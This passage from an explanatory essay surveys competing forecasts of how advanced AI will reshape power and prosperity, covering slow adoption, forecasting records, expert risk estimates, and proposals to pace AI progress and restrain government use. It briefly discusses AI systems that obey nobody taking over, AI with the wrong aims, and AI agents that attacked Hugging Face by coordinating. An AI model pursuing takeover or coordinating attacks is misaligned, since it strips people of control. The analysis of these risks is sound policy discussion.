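The philosopher Émile Torres argues against both replacement and handover, saying that almost nobody wants either. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) argues that supporters have hardly considered how the transition would happen. A tiny community would be making an irreversible decision for the about 8.3 billion people alive. Some supporters expect people to change their minds once they understand what they are being offered. Torres strongly doubts this, because most people don't want to become software or build an empire among the stars, and might resist.

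Torres cites no survey to support the claim that practically everyone is opposed. The argument would still hold if only a large minority were, since they could start a war if they believed they were fighting for their species' survival. The argument is less fair to Alexander, whom Torres counts among those who favour extinction. As Torres describes it, Alexander's future transforms only people who want to be transformed. That future still raises Teslo's objection about consent to AI rule, but wanting it is different from wanting humanity to disappear.

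### Change at the speed of institutions

In all these futures, very capable AI soon transforms the world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the transformation would take decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed society enormously.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital, for example, may have to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes before patients benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control throughout, and they expect a growing share of jobs to consist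 of supervising AI.

In this theory, change can stay slow even if AI keeps improving. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better design wouldn't give a model a medical licence or shorten a ten-year trial to a month. These limits give governments and organisations many opportunities to shape what happens.

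Electricity is the classic precedent for slow change. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else the same. The economic historian Paul David showed that the gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work.

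In November 2026, after a year in which AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three researchers call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take recursive self-improvement seriously, though they see a growing gap between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change.

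Kapoor and colleagues think people should look for ways to shorten the delay rather than simply be glad of it. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they would ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They criticise AI company heads for ignoring such obstacles, and defenders of existing institutions for treating the obstacles as permanent.

The best evidence so far for slow change is that AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on the economy. In little more than a year, models went from failing at most hard mathematics to solving nearly all of a leading benchmark, while American productivity kept growing at an ordinary rate. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026 was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has acknowledged.

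The strongest argument against expecting slow change is that people who expected it have usually been wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Skilled forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it slightly.

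| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's own forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

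Todd also reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd says events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered wildly aggressive.

Forecasters looking one year ahead evidently did much better than the researchers who tried to predict when a famous problem would be solved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40 percent, against an actual 40.7) and close on several other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills.

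Most of Todd's examples concern capability, which can grow quickly under Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. The last two rows of the table, revenue and use at work, are more of a problem for their theory because they measure adoption. Both beat expectations but are still small. Revenue of $100 billion is about a third of one percent of American output, and people still did more than 94 percent of work tasks without AI at the end of 2025. Todd concedes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on total output or employment by now.

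Eighteen months is too short to tell a three-year delay from a thirty-year one. Electricity took decades partly because owners had to rebuild their factories, but a company can start using a new AI model within a day. New companies can also organise around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that can't change. If machines eventually do the testing, training and reorganising, adoption might no longer depend on how fast people can learn.

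Laws and safety rules that slow AI down are harder for technology to overcome, but people can remove them. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments waive their regulations in the special economic zones because each fears the other's weapons. A government that believed it was losing a race might give up such limits quickly.

Change may not stay slow forever. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's but don't try to predict what comes after it. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have foreseen computers. Slow change would give people more time to prevent a takeover or share the gains, but they might still do neither.

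## What would decide between the outcomes

Abundance is about how much people have and authoritarian rule is about who decides, so a country could end up with either, both or neither. All four combinations already exist among countries today.

| | Most citizens live comfortably | Most citizens are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can remove their rulers | Norway | Malawi |
| Citizens cannot remove their rulers | Kuwait | North Korea |

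Norwegians have a large oil fund and can vote out the government that manages it. The AI equivalent of this would be a country where machines had multiplied output by ten, citizens got a good share of that output, and elections still changed policy.

Malawi is one of the world's poorest countries, but in 2020 its judges annulled the president's re-election because of irregularities, and voters then replaced him. The AI equivalent would be milder, with expensive robots, scarce energy or legal limits keeping a country about as rich as it is now while its courts and elections kept working.

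Citizens of Kuwait and the other Gulf monarchies come closest to living in comfort without political power. Oil pays for Kuwaitis' free schools and health care, they pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. They had the strongest parliament in the Gulf, which could question ministers and force them out. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, but the salaries and benefits continued. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work and can't vote. If machines did that work, people in other countries could live much as Kuwaitis do, comfortably but at their ruler's discretion.

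In North Korea, a famine killed at least several hundred thousand people in the 1990s, and the ruling family stayed in power. AI could produce a less extreme version of this, with a poor population and a secure ruler, if it became very good at cognitive work while robots stayed expensive. Output might rise only a little without much more physical production. But reading people's messages is cognitive work, so rulers could use AI to control people years before it produced material abundance.

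Wealth may partly protect democracy. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer per person than Argentina was in 1975. But most democracies above that level had become rich through their people's work, which also gave the people leverage, so the finding may not apply to income from machines.

### How fast machines cross the threshold

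If AI overtakes people quickly, it is more likely that a few people will end up deciding the outcome. METR found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, horizons would be a thousand times longer by the time a law that took three years to draft, pass and enforce took effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He fears that AI could give someone enormous power before courts and legislatures had adapted, creating the conditions for "a surprise seizure of power".

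Speed also widens the leading company's advantage over its rivals and leaves less time for investment to support wages.

Going slowly has drawbacks, however. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If Amodei is right about what AI could do for medicine, then with a delay of even one year, a great many people would die who could have been saved. A slow transition also makes the loss of human influence harder to notice.

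### How many companies and governments hold the strongest systems

Wide access makes it harder for a tyrant to monopolise AI, but it puts dangerous abilities in more hands. Central control does the reverse. A toy calculation shows how the two effects compare. Suppose each holder of a dangerous system has a 1 percent chance each year of misusing it disastrously or letting someone steal it. If one holder tries to seize power, each of the others has an even chance of stopping the attempt. With $n$ holders,

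$$P(\text{disaster}) = 1-0.99^{n}, \qquad P(\text{takeover stopped}) = 1-0.5^{\,n-1}$$

| Holders | Chance of a disaster in a year | Chance that rivals stop a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 3% | 75% |
| 5 | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |

The probabilities are only illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The first few rivals provide nearly all the protection against a takeover, while the risk of disaster keeps rising with each new holder. That favours a handful of holders over one or a hundred, but only if they are independent. Five companies in the same country might not be, because they might all obey the same government.

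Competition also pushes prices down, which helps abundance. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write in *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". But competition also gives each company a reason to release a system before it is safe.

Companies can partly avoid the conflict by letting everyone use a system over the internet while keeping its weights private. They can then refuse requests for help designing weapons and cut off anyone who misuses the system. This spreads the benefits of AI better than it spreads power, because the company, or a government that gives it orders, can also cut off people who haven't misused the system.

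### Whom the systems obey, and when people secure their rights

If the strongest AI systems obey nobody, people decide very little, and how well they live depends on the systems' goals. If the systems obey their owners completely, the owners decide. Research that makes AI follow instructions more reliably therefore reduces the risk that machines will take over, but it can also make it easier for one person to use them to take over. Systems that refuse illegal orders would reduce both risks. Someone would still have to decide what they refuse, which was the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

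The order of events also matters, because bargaining for rights is easier while rulers still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, whereas Kuwait adopted its constitution in 1962, when the state was already living on oil revenue and needed little from its citizens. Two countries can't prove a rule, and Kuwait's parliament did survive, with interruptions, for six decades. Securing rights early also makes widely shared abundance more likely, because people can use those rights to demand a share of what machines produce.

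A government powerful enough to tax AI companies and stop them from taking control could use the same power against its citizens. Courts and elections can restrain it only while officials still obey them.

### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm AI might do within five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

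The list contained 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, then assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective steps. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

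| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI with the wrong aims | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thought safeguards would more than halve the danger from competition but reduce the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. One participant said this was because the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which then helps them stay ahead. The ranking is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for concentration of power runs from 12 to 25 percent. Still, experts rated concentration of power almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, so neither side of the conflict over access clearly outweighs the other.

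The 18 percent from Saeri and colleagues is for a category that combines concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so it is not the probability of a dictatorship. They also counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, although that is less than 0.1 percent of the world's yearly output. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study covered only harms, so it provides no estimate of how likely abundance is.

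### Proposals to slow AI down

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His follow-up at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the most advanced AI. He still opposes a pause, which he thinks is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

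The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a company couldn't use its newest model to improve the next one. A fixed wait would set a minimum time for each generation, so progress couldn't accelerate without limit. But the company's older models could keep doing research during the wait, which weakens the limit.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, which suggests that even a short delay can be useful.

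In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls 14 days absurdly little. He compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop, whereas Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that self-improvement runs through six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would delay it by 12 weeks at most, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by up to 12 to 18 months, long enough for a legislature to act.

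A longer wait is harder for one company or country to accept alone. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* describes how competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes even a simple pause hard to imagine. If leading Chinese models are still about three months behind, a 90-day wait that only American companies observed could use up much of the American lead. Amodei therefore also wants coordination with China, while keeping export controls on chips.

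OpenAI proposes limiting how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it improves. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on a series of capability limits, set relative to people, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

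$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Companies can all calculate perplexity on the same text, but it doesn't measure what a model can do with tools, more time to reason or a thousand copies of itself. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face became more dangerous by working together, which wouldn't have changed their perplexity.

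Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. In December Altman repeated the call, saying he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. Sanders reports that Altman wants limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go" but doesn't expect them to last forever, because he thinks people will get smarter too.

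A limit like this could help people understand and control AI but still not protect their jobs. Machines don't have to be far better than people to cross the threshold, so companies could obey a strict limit on superintelligence while wages collapsed and citizens lost their economic leverage.

### Limits on using AI against citizens

In his June essay, Amodei proposes rules for how governments use AI, which would directly affect who decides. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following commands. A court or legal review panel might control an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek legitimate oversight. The rules would bar the military and police from using fully autonomous weapons against Americans, though Amodei accepts that democracies may need such weapons against foreign enemies.

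These rules would replace some of the protection soldiers provide by refusing orders. They wouldn't stop a leader who could retrain the weapons or disable the switch, so judges would need technical control as well as legal authority. A leader could also turn an army built for foreign wars on people at home, which makes a ban on domestic use hard to enforce without such control.

Amodei would also stop government agencies from buying bulk data about citizens from private companies and analysing it for domestic surveillance. He would give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, the right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government was using against them. This right would help most where the government still had to persuade a judge. A defendant with an equally good model could still be at a disadvantage if the prosecutor could run a thousand copies.

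Amodei thinks AI companies need checks too. His example is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold his own company, Anthropic, to its mission. A check that a company designs for itself is better than none, but it can't replace a regulator or court that the company doesn't control.

### Whether the rules would serve the companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules that serve their own interests instead of the public's. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). In September he had told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and the title of its article states his position: *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

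Large companies can benefit from expensive rules. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.04 percent. Some legislative bills apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that this threshold spares them the burden.

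Critics of big companies share part of this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Leaving safety to developers, as Sacks prefers, would give those companies more freedom to decide for everyone else.

A company can also capture regulation by making it weak. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic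 said it would revise the draft. The episode is a good reason to judge a company's proposals by their legal text rather than by the company's essays.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and might pass stronger AI rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that they seem to be taking voters' unhappiness about AI seriously, but that the White House could be unreceptive.

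Even rules that no company had shaped could concentrate power. Amodei suggests letting the government block the training or release of AI models. A president with that authority could approve models from friendly companies and hold back the others. In June Amodei proposed limiting this authority to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), relying on third-party assessments and adding protections against political favouritism. Those safeguards would help if the courts enforced them against the president.

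The outcome also depends on whether a government blocks a model's release or its use inside the company. If it blocks only the release, the company can still use the model for its own research, and the gap between the company and the public grows. A waiting period on internal research slows the company itself. A rule that the public must get each model before its developer can use it for automated research would narrow the gap further, but it would give more people dangerous abilities sooner. Altman mentioned that idea in December and said that limits on self-improvement seemed more important to him.
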